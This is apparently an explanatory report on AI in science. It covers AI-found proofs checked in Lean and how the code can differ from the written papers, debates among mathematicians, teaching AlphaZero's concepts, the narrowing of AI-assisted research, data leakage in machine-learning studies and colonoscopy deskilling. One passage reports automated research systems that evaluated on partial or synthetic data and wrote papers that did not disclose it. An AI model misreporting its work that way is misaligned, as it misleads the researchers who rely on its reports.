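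OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Researchers gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of AI agents. The agents were copies of a model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message each other. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that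 lets a computer check every step.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the way to the proof, far more than anyone could read. People can know that the theorem is true without reading them, but the messages matter for deciding who deserves credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this and says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public. But it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, so even OpenAI cannot say exactly what the result rests on.

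### What Lean checks

Mathematicians turned to computer checking because human referees could not fully check some proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that after four years of work, twelve referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which finished in 2014.

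Checking a proof in this way is called formal verification. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. One part of Lean expands the shortcuts in the code into a minimal logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the Navier–Stokes proof passed when members of the Lean community ran it through checkers they had built themselves.

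Hallucination does little harm here, because a made-up step fails the check. The kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof, so the denominator of Kamitani and Shirakawa's ratio is close to zero. A company can therefore attempt thousands of problems and publish only its successes without weakening the evidence for any of them.

But the kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code means what people think it means. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, calls this the one thing that such software cannot guarantee. A statement can go wrong, for example, when it uses subtraction. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another has to give a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0.

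Now suppose someone wants to refute Fermat's Last Theorem, which says in the case of cubes that no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. Euler proved this case in the eighteenth century. The would-be refuter moves everything to one side and asks Lean to confirm that there are positive natural numbers with

$$x^3 + y^3 - z^3 = 0$$

On paper this is the same equation, but in Lean x = 1, y = 1 and z = 2 solve it, because 1 + 1 − 8 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since the statement as written is true. But the statement is useless, because it means only that one cube can be at least as big as the sum of two others. Using integers instead of natural numbers would fix the problem. A mathematician would spot this mistake in seconds, but a statement about fluids depends on long chains of definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake.

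Such mistakes happen in practice. In January, members of the Lean community (2026) discussed a claim about Navier–Stokes that relied on a formal statement from a public collection. One member, Tomas Skrivan, thought the statement was wrong and remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated and full of issues.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean. In a post on its blog on 12 November, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof that someone describes as checked in Lean. Eight days later Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Xataka applies Buzzard's questions to it:

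| Buzzard's question | The Riemann proof |
| --- | --- |
| Is the statement the right one? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, takes one line, and Alpöge did not write it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file. |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Yes, according to a separate comparison tool. |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Apparently not. Every kernel accepted it, and it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. |

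Software can largely answer the last three questions, however long the proof is. The first needs someone who understands the subject, but they only have to read the statement and its definitions. This makes formal verification a much better check than anything available for AlphaFold 3 or MatterGen. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof the day after the announcement. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

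### When the paper and the code differ

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof both as Lean code and as a 166-page paper, and a reader might assume that the code confirms the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it does not. They begin with an easy example, the theorem that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1, so the factorisation cannot be right. The model used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced code that Lean accepted. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation could conclude that the original argument was sound.

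They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the code is weaker because it needs *m* + 5, and it reaches its bound through a different sum. The paper and the code also give different formulas and arguments for an estimate involving the fluid's pressure.

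Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem holds either way. But a mathematician who wants to understand it will read the paper, which is the part nobody has verified, and would need to check any lemma separately before reusing it.

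Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because a translator has to resolve ambiguities in the text. This result is about all possible texts, so it does not show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. Their examples from Navier–Stokes are better evidence that the problem is real.

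### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released much more mathematics, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of those without Lean proofs might contain errors.

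OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The three withdrawn manuscripts are only 0.4% of the 722, but their flaws were found within a day, when hardly anyone had read the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

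OpenAI selected 722 manuscripts from the results on 4,000 problems. This selection does not weaken the checked results, but it weakens the evidence for the rest in the way that Kamitani and Shirakawa describe. An unchecked manuscript may be convincing because it is right or because OpenAI picked it from a large pool of plausible text.

Specialists have to do the work of finding out. Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. The list of abstracts alone is about 40 pages long. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile looked at some of the papers and found that they cited other people's work better. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have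 announced the verified manuscripts first, which would have spared mathematicians much of this work.

Lean cannot confirm OpenAI's claims about the model itself. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can run the model. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders can already confirm individual theorems, but they need the failures to learn which kinds of problem the model is bad at.

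### What is a proof for?

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using their subject. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, by one of the medallists, reproduces the text (Tao, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems and could speed up real mathematical study, but they object that solving problems was only ever a means to understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they nearly always had to invent new ideas to do it. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years until they were fit for a textbook. The medallists fear that companies that use problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions will produce answers without the rest of this process. They also point out that mathematicians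 often give students problems to develop their skills, whether or not anyone needs the answer.

This view of proof long predates current models. Schneider quotes the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who wrote a quarter of a century ago that "theorems are the headlines, proofs are the inside story". Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another of the 25, compares an AI proof to being airdropped onto the summit of Everest, according to the Hindustan Times article *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

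In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, and began by writing out the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 have differences of 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, which all differ by 6. Gowers found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant row of n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it made later lessons on polynomials much easier to understand.

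Gowers disagrees with the letter about what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to gain understanding, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers thinks the field has benefited from both, and does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. According to Schneider, Gowers also expects the poor quality of AI-written proofs to be a temporary annoyance.

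There is some evidence that experts can learn what the machine found. Outside mathematicians checked OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Quanta Magazine describes another proof, by Alpöge, who apologised for how bad the write-up was. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that human mathematics already includes proofs too large for one person to absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took decades and fills thousands of pages. Nguyen expects that it may take a "village of mathematicians" to understand some AI proofs too.

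The comparison with finite simple groups supports the medallists' position as much as Nguyen's. Each part of that proof had an author who understood it and could answer questions, but no one can do the same for the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. Engel's note and the companion paper also took experts' time, and experts can spare time for one important result more easily than for hundreds at once.

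Models may well learn to write up their proofs better, which would answer the complaint that AI proofs are unreadable but not the one about training mathematicians. Gowers might not have understood difference sequences as well if, at 11, he had been given a clear account of them instead of discovering them himself. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Tao went further than the letter in an October lecture at the California Institute of Technology, calling blind optimisation of problem-solving "actively harmful" to the long-term health of mathematics. It is too early for good evidence on whether he is right, since most of these proofs are less than three months old and mathematicians often take years to absorb a major one.

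### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a more direct test of whether experts can learn from an opaque model. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It may therefore use ideas that no human player has thought of. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players did not have, unlike Feldman and Skolnick, who studied AlphaFold 3 for properties that biologists had already named. Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the new concepts to players.

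Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that human games did not already account for and that another network could learn from examples. As puzzles, they used positions that showed each pattern especially clearly. Four leading grandmasters tried some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

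Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) explains why Kim used puzzles instead of verbal explanations. Kim drew on the educational idea of a "zone of proximal development", which is what learners can't yet do alone but can do with help. A concept just beyond what a grandmaster knows may have no name, but the grandmaster can learn it from well-chosen examples.

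The experiment shows that players can learn concepts from a machine, but not how much they benefit or for how long. Four players are too few to estimate what a typical grandmaster would gain, or to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice and luck. The players also improved on positions chosen to display the concepts, where applying a concept is easier than recognising when it applies in a tournament game.

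A better score also does not show that a player understands the idea. A grandmaster can learn to choose the right move without being able to say why, and would then have acquired some of AlphaZero's opacity along with some of its skill. The players' comments suggested that they grasped part of the reasoning, but it is hard to judge how much. Skill without explanation is a bigger problem in science than in chess, because scientists have to explain their methods to colleagues.

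According to the same article, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Mathematics may be an exception, because students already learn from exercises with known answers. A teacher could set lemmas from a checked proof as problems, which would preserve some of the struggle that the medallists value. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works with a long AI proof.

### Physics that physicists cannot follow

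Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because physics aims to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn thinks researchers can avoid it by building tools, perhaps with AI, that break a solution into pieces small enough for people to understand.

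Something close to this has already happened with Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians had not shown that it is mathematically sound. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of part of this Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists accepted it two weeks later. The committee released about a million lines of Lean code after checking that the code corresponded to the problem, but held back the 1,147-page written proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand".

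The dispute that followed was about whether the theorem was the one the prize requires, which Lean cannot check. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that OpenAI has proved only a weak form of existence. He quotes the official problem description, which specifically excludes this form unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. Edward Witten, who helped to write that description, nevertheless calls the proof a "very important milestone". Both could be right, since a theorem can be important without meeting the terms of the prize. A reader who knew only that Lean had checked the proof would not know which form of existence had been proved.

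Other groups are also trying Krenn's remedy. Woit reports that within hours of the code's release, they were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. This supports Gowers's view that poor write-ups will not last. But Bastounis and colleagues found that an AI-written paper can differ from the code it accompanies, so physicists who read one of these explanations could learn an argument that the kernel never checked. A safer tool would link each part of the explanation to a specific statement in the code. A physicist could then check whether the statement means what the explanation claims, and let Lean check the steps in between.

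## The scientific literature: what changes as machine learning spreads

Even when scientists have good reasons to rely on each model they use, science can become narrower or less reliable, because the models also influence what scientists study and how they test it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They do not think better models would remove the risk, because it comes from how people trust and use models. Other researchers have since tested parts of this argument with data on millions of papers.

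### Four roles and three illusions

Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, sorted the uses of AI that scientists propose in their papers into four roles. As an Oracle, AI reads papers that scientists don't have time to read and suggests hypotheses. As a Surrogate, it simulates data that are expensive to collect, such as survey participants' answers. As a Quant, it finds patterns in datasets too large or complex for people to analyse. As an Arbiter, it reviews papers or predicts which findings will replicate. Each role creates work for the others, since more simulated data need more analysis and lead to more papers to read and review.

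In all four roles, AI seems to offer faster and more objective research, so scientists may start to treat it as an expert colleague. People easily mistake a colleague's understanding for their own. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, without any basis. Other studies found similar effects when people searched the internet for explanations or answered test questions with AI assistance.

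Messeri and Crockett expect three illusions to follow. Under the illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist believes they understand something because their model predicts it with 97% accuracy, even though the model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, researchers began to use more questionnaires and fewer measures of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents everyone's, when it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

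The paper makes an argument and does not measure how common these illusions are among scientists. Measuring that would require asking scientists how well they understand a subject and then testing them, with and without AI tools. But if the argument is right, some of the consequences should be visible in published research. Scientists who use AI would publish more papers on a narrower range of topics, methods that predict would displace methods that explain, and authors and reviewers would miss inflated results.

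### Do AI-assisted papers cover fewer topics?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, tested the first two predictions on 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the papers that used AI, they trained a language model on titles and abstracts, with papers from AI journals and conferences as positive examples. Its F1 score, measured against experts' labels on a sample, was 0.875. An F1 score falls both when a model flags the wrong papers and when it misses the right ones. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. It could not detect AI use that a title and abstract did not reveal.

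Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers defined AI users. They counted anyone who had published an AI-assisted paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, someone with 100 papers would have a 63% chance of counting as a user, compared with 5% for someone with five papers. Users would then have longer publication lists even if AI made no difference. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage among people who had published continuously for years, and among people with similar early careers, so AI may well contribute to the gap.

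To measure the range of topics, they used software that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI-assisted papers from a field, found the centre $c$ of their points $p_i$, and measured how far the most distant paper was from it:

$$\text{knowledge extent} = \max_{i} \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

They did the same for 1,000 other papers from the field and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The median extent of the AI-assisted papers was 4.63% smaller. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

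The 4.63% shrinkage that the abstract reports in the volume of topics studied is a difference in distance between AI-assisted papers and other papers. It does not mean that science has lost nearly 5% of its topics since adopting AI. AI-assisted papers are under 1% of the total, and the remaining papers still cover the wider range. The measure also depends on the single most distant paper in each sample, although the team also found AI-assisted papers to be more concentrated when using a second measure without this weakness. Abstracts that all mention neural networks may lie closer together because of that shared vocabulary alone, even if their subjects are just as varied. A comparison with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would help to settle this.

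It is also unclear whether AI causes the narrowing. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was almost unrelated to how popular, influential or well funded a topic was, but was more common where data were plentiful. AI might be drawing scientists away from questions with little data, which would narrow science as a whole. Or the scientists who adopt AI might already have been working on data-rich questions, in which case they have not changed topics. Either explanation would fit the data, and the team acknowledges that it cannot fully establish causation. Following the same scientists before and after they adopt AI would be a better test.

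AlphaFold 2 provides a better test, because biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost overnight in July 2021. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one, so in this case an AI model broadened research. Biologists also kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, so the model did not replace the work that supplies its training data. Hill and Stein have found no similar shift in early drug development so far.

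These results are compatible if scientists choose topics according to the data available. A scientist who trains a model needs a large dataset and will look for a topic that has one. AlphaFold 2 instead gave biologists information about proteins for which they had none, so they could move to neglected topics. The effect of AI on a field's range of topics may therefore depend on whether its scientists mostly train models or mostly use existing ones. The biologists who moved to neglected proteins also had no experimental structures against which to check the predictions they relied on.

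Hao and colleagues also report that papers citing the same AI-assisted work are less likely to cite one another. For each paper, they looked at all the papers that cite it and measured the share of possible pairs in which one cites the other. Ten citing papers form 45 pairs, so nine linked pairs would give a score of 20%. Scores were 22% lower for papers citing AI-assisted work, which in this example would mean seven linked pairs instead of nine. Scientists seem to concentrate on a few well-known AI papers without building on each other's work. The team notes that overlapping work can help confirm results, but teams that do not read each other's work are less likely to notice when their results conflict.

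### From explaining to predicting

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures of data analysis. Some analysts build transparent models to learn how a process works, and others accept any model that predicts well. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) looked for a shift between the two cultures in 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts mention at least one of 255 techniques. They labelled techniques such as linear and logistic regression as inference, because researchers can see how each factor relates to the outcome, and deep learning as prediction.

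Logistic regression is the most common technique over the whole period, appearing in 11% of the papers. But since 2016 both kinds of regression have lost share while deep learning has grown rapidly, including in medicine, where researchers have traditionally wanted models they could interpret. The study divides the change into two waves. From 2015 to 2021, researchers adopted neural networks that they trained on their own data and could describe in a methods section. Since 2022, the fastest growth has been in large language models such as ChatGPT. With these, the researcher often controls only the prompt, while a company controls the training data and updates.

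The second wave is more worrying for anyone who wants to check a result, but the evidence that regression is declining is weaker than it looks. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that regression in the health and social sciences is growing more slowly than the disciplines are. Their measure, however, as they describe it, compares the growth of regression's share of the machine learning papers with the growth of the whole discipline. If a discipline and its regression papers both grew by 5% in a year while its machine learning papers grew by 20%, regression would have kept pace with the discipline. The measure would still show a decline, because regression's share of the machine learning papers would have fallen by an eighth. They also compared individual fields before and after 2015, and found that regression held steady in the social sciences, business and economics.

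The labels are also rough, because researchers can use the same technique for different purposes. Political scientists, for instance, use logistic regression both to explain civil wars and to predict them.

### How a test can leak its answers

Several papers had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, which made this research a good place to look for inflated results. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 12 papers on predicting civil war that tested their models on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained serious errors, and they were the only four that claimed complex models performed better.

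All four errors were forms of data leakage, which makes a test easier than it looks. To test a model fairly, a researcher sets some cases aside, trains the model on the rest, and checks its predictions on the unseen cases. In these papers, the models had already received information about the answers.

In the earliest of the four papers, Muchlinski and colleagues used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Their test data had gaps, as data on poor and war-torn countries often do, and they filled these with estimates, a standard procedure called imputation. But they filled in the training and test data together, which gave the imputation software access to whether each test case had ended in war.

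Suppose that in the training data the economy shrank by 2% on average in years when a war began and grew by 3% in other years. One test case has no figure for growth. The software that fills in missing values has access to the outcome, in this case that a war began, so it enters a number near −2%. The model then correctly predicts war from that number, although nobody measured the economy's growth. To avoid this, the researcher has to fill the gap without using the outcome.

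A few missing values might have done little harm, but *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021), an early draft of the study, reports that over 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and that 70 of the 90 variables had no real values there at all. The test data therefore consisted almost entirely of numbers generated by software that had access to the outcomes being predicted.

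The error then spread to two later papers. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, took the training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in and split them into new training and test sets. Both papers found that complex models did much better. This seemed to be independent confirmation of the original result, but both had reused its flawed data. Wang missed the error despite setting out to expose errors in the original paper.

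The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, had a different problem. It used nearly every variable in an existing dataset as an input, including several that recorded civil wars according to other sources, so its model was partly predicting civil war from data that already recorded it. Without those variables, no model did better than assuming that each country's outcome would be the same as the previous year's.

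After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random case of war as riskier than a random case of peace. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but the complex models gained more because they pick up accidental patterns more easily. Critics of brute inductivism doubt that a good record of prediction is enough reason to trust a model, and in these papers the reported record was also wrong.

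### Why specialists miss it

Political scientists made the imputation error by following standard practice in their own field. Researchers who want to explain past wars routinely fill in missing values across the whole dataset at once, because they have no unseen cases to keep separate. This becomes an error only when the aim changes to prediction. Someone who borrows a predictive method can therefore introduce leakage by following a rule that had worked well in the field for years.

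A machine learning expert would probably have caught that mistake but might have missed the one in the fourth paper. The leaking variables there had names such as "cowwars" and "sdwars", and only someone who knows the conflict datasets would realise what they record. Similarly, a model that predicts high blood pressure will score well if its inputs include whether the patient takes drugs for high blood pressure. A doctor would see at once that such a model is useless, but a programmer might not.

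Referees were unlikely to find these errors, because none was visible in the papers' text. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by reading the code. Few referees have time to do that, and many journals do not ask authors to supply their code. Nine of the 12 papers also lacked any test of whether the differences between models could be due to chance. One of the nine had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, and its model's AUC of 0.85 had a plausible range of 0.66 to 0.95.

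### How common is leakage, and how much does it matter?

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counted 329 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The published version revised this to 294 a year later. The two researchers also keep a running list on a Princeton University web page of the same name, which now gives 648 papers in 30 fields. They last updated it in May 2024, and researchers were still citing the figure of 648 two years later.

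The total shows that leakage occurs in many fields, but not how common it is, because the total grows as more papers are reviewed. The reviews also differ greatly. One found problems in 156 of 171 papers that used machine learning on legal cases, while another found them in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers. According to *scicode-lint* (2026), van de Mortel and van Wingen more recently found that 45% of the brain-scan studies in one meta-analysis had procedures consistent with leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. They also point out that a paper with leakage may still have reached a true conclusion.

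Some types of leakage inflate a score more than others. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared the results of correct and deliberately flawed versions of the same analysis on 2,047 datasets.

| What the researcher does wrong | Average rise in AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Uses test data when rescaling or encoding the inputs | under 0.005 |
| Uses test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
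| Tries several models and reports the one that does best on the test data | 0.040 |
| Trains with ten random starting points and reports the best | 0.045 |

The mistake in the table's first row has little effect, though it is the one textbooks warn about most. Trying several things and reporting the best has a larger effect, as in Kamitani and Shirakawa's example of a researcher who shows only the best of 20 attempts. Copies of the same case in the training and test data can have an even larger effect, raising AUC by over 0.07 in extreme settings.

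Roth's results do not excuse Muchlinski and colleagues, even though imputation is also a way of preparing data. In an ordinary dataset, the test cases barely affect how a researcher rescales the inputs, but in the civil war data the software had created nearly all the test values partly from the answers. A type of leakage that is harmless on average can still invalidate a particular study. Roth tested only ordinary tables of data with two possible outcomes, so the figures may not apply to images, text or protein structures.

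### Would a checklist help?

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which they argue that the test data was not used in building the model, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the population their claim is about. In their own trial, Kapoor and Narayanan found that the sheet would have exposed the leak in all four civil war papers, but they already knew what was wrong with those papers. A stronger test would give the sheet to researchers who do not know that their analysis has a leak and count how many find it.

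A later checklist, REFORMS, covers the reporting of machine learning studies in general. The *REFORMS checklist template* has 32 questions in eight modules. For each question, the researcher either states where the paper answers it or justifies leaving it out. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, the developers' post on AI Snake Oil, gives the example of a cancer study published in *Nature* in 2020 that had collected more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it.

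Checklists take little effort, and a specific question can make a researcher notice an inherited habit. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that checklists have limits. A researcher can give a wrong answer in good faith, and the completed sheet may then reassure referees who know no more about machine learning than the researcher does. Nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Openness allowed outsiders to correct the civil war papers and MatterGen's mistaken claim of novelty.

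Researchers in the second wave that Méndez Isla and colleagues describe cannot answer some of the questions. A researcher who tests a commercial language model on published cases usually cannot find out whether those cases were in its training data. When research is automated, the person who signs the checklist may also not know what the software did. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes tests of AI systems that run experiments and write them up. In some runs a system evaluated its model on only part of the data, or on new synthetic data, and the paper it generated did not disclose this. Systems have improved a lot since then, but someone still has to compare the paper with what the system did.

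### The case for prediction

Prediction is still as worthy an aim as explanation. People need to know where a hurricane will go even if nobody can explain the forecast, and predictions are also good tests of explanations. Political scientists began asking for predictions of unseen wars partly because a theory can fit every past war and still be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves welcome predictive modelling, and Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that the tension between prediction and explanation is much older than modern AI.

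In the corrected civil war studies, the logistic regression models predicted about as well as the complex models, even though they came from earlier work that aimed to explain wars and nobody had tuned them to predict. This fair test of prediction was useful because it showed that researchers who want to know why wars start can keep an interpretable model and lose almost no accuracy.

Defenders of machine learning can also point out that fields have found and corrected such errors before. Genomics is the best example. Early studies of gene activity often measured thousands of genes in a few dozen patients, picked the genes that best separated the sick from the healthy, and only then set some patients aside for testing, so the test patients' data had already been used to choose the genes. Roth writes that Ambroise and McLachlan showed in 2002 that this severely biased the results, and that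 Varma and Simon confirmed a similar problem with choosing between models in 2006.

The simple remedy is to set the test patients aside before selecting the inputs. But people who later borrow a method may not learn of a published correction. Princeton University's list includes a 2022 review of 41 genomics papers. In 23 of those papers, researchers had selected the inputs using the training and test data together, 20 years after Ambroise and McLachlan's warning.

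## Colonoscopy: do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

Researchers can correct a leaking test if they still have the code and data, but a professional who stops practising a skill may not regain it so easily. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through reliance on a tool that does the work instead. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for it because hospitals already record how often doctors find lesions. The AI marks suspicious areas on live video. Because it detects rather than generates, it cannot invent a structure as AlphaFold 3 can, but it is relevant to this report because researchers have directly measured how well its users perform when it is off.

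### What the tool marks and what doctors count

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining, mostly while drawing the tube back out. The doctor looks for polyps, and above all for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, and removes them on the spot. The standard measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate:

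$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\text{colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma}}{\text{all colonoscopies}}$$

Patients of doctors with a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The measure is crude because a doctor who finds one of a patient's five adenomas scores as well as a doctor who finds all five.

The AI draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides what to do about it. If the doctor removes the polyp, a pathologist examines it under a microscope, so the hospital learns whether it was an adenoma. But nobody examines a lesion that both the doctor and the AI missed. It may become a cancer years later, and the patient may never learn that a doctor could have prevented it.

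### The Polish study

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool called ENDO-AID as part of a trial. It came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors were highly experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

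| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
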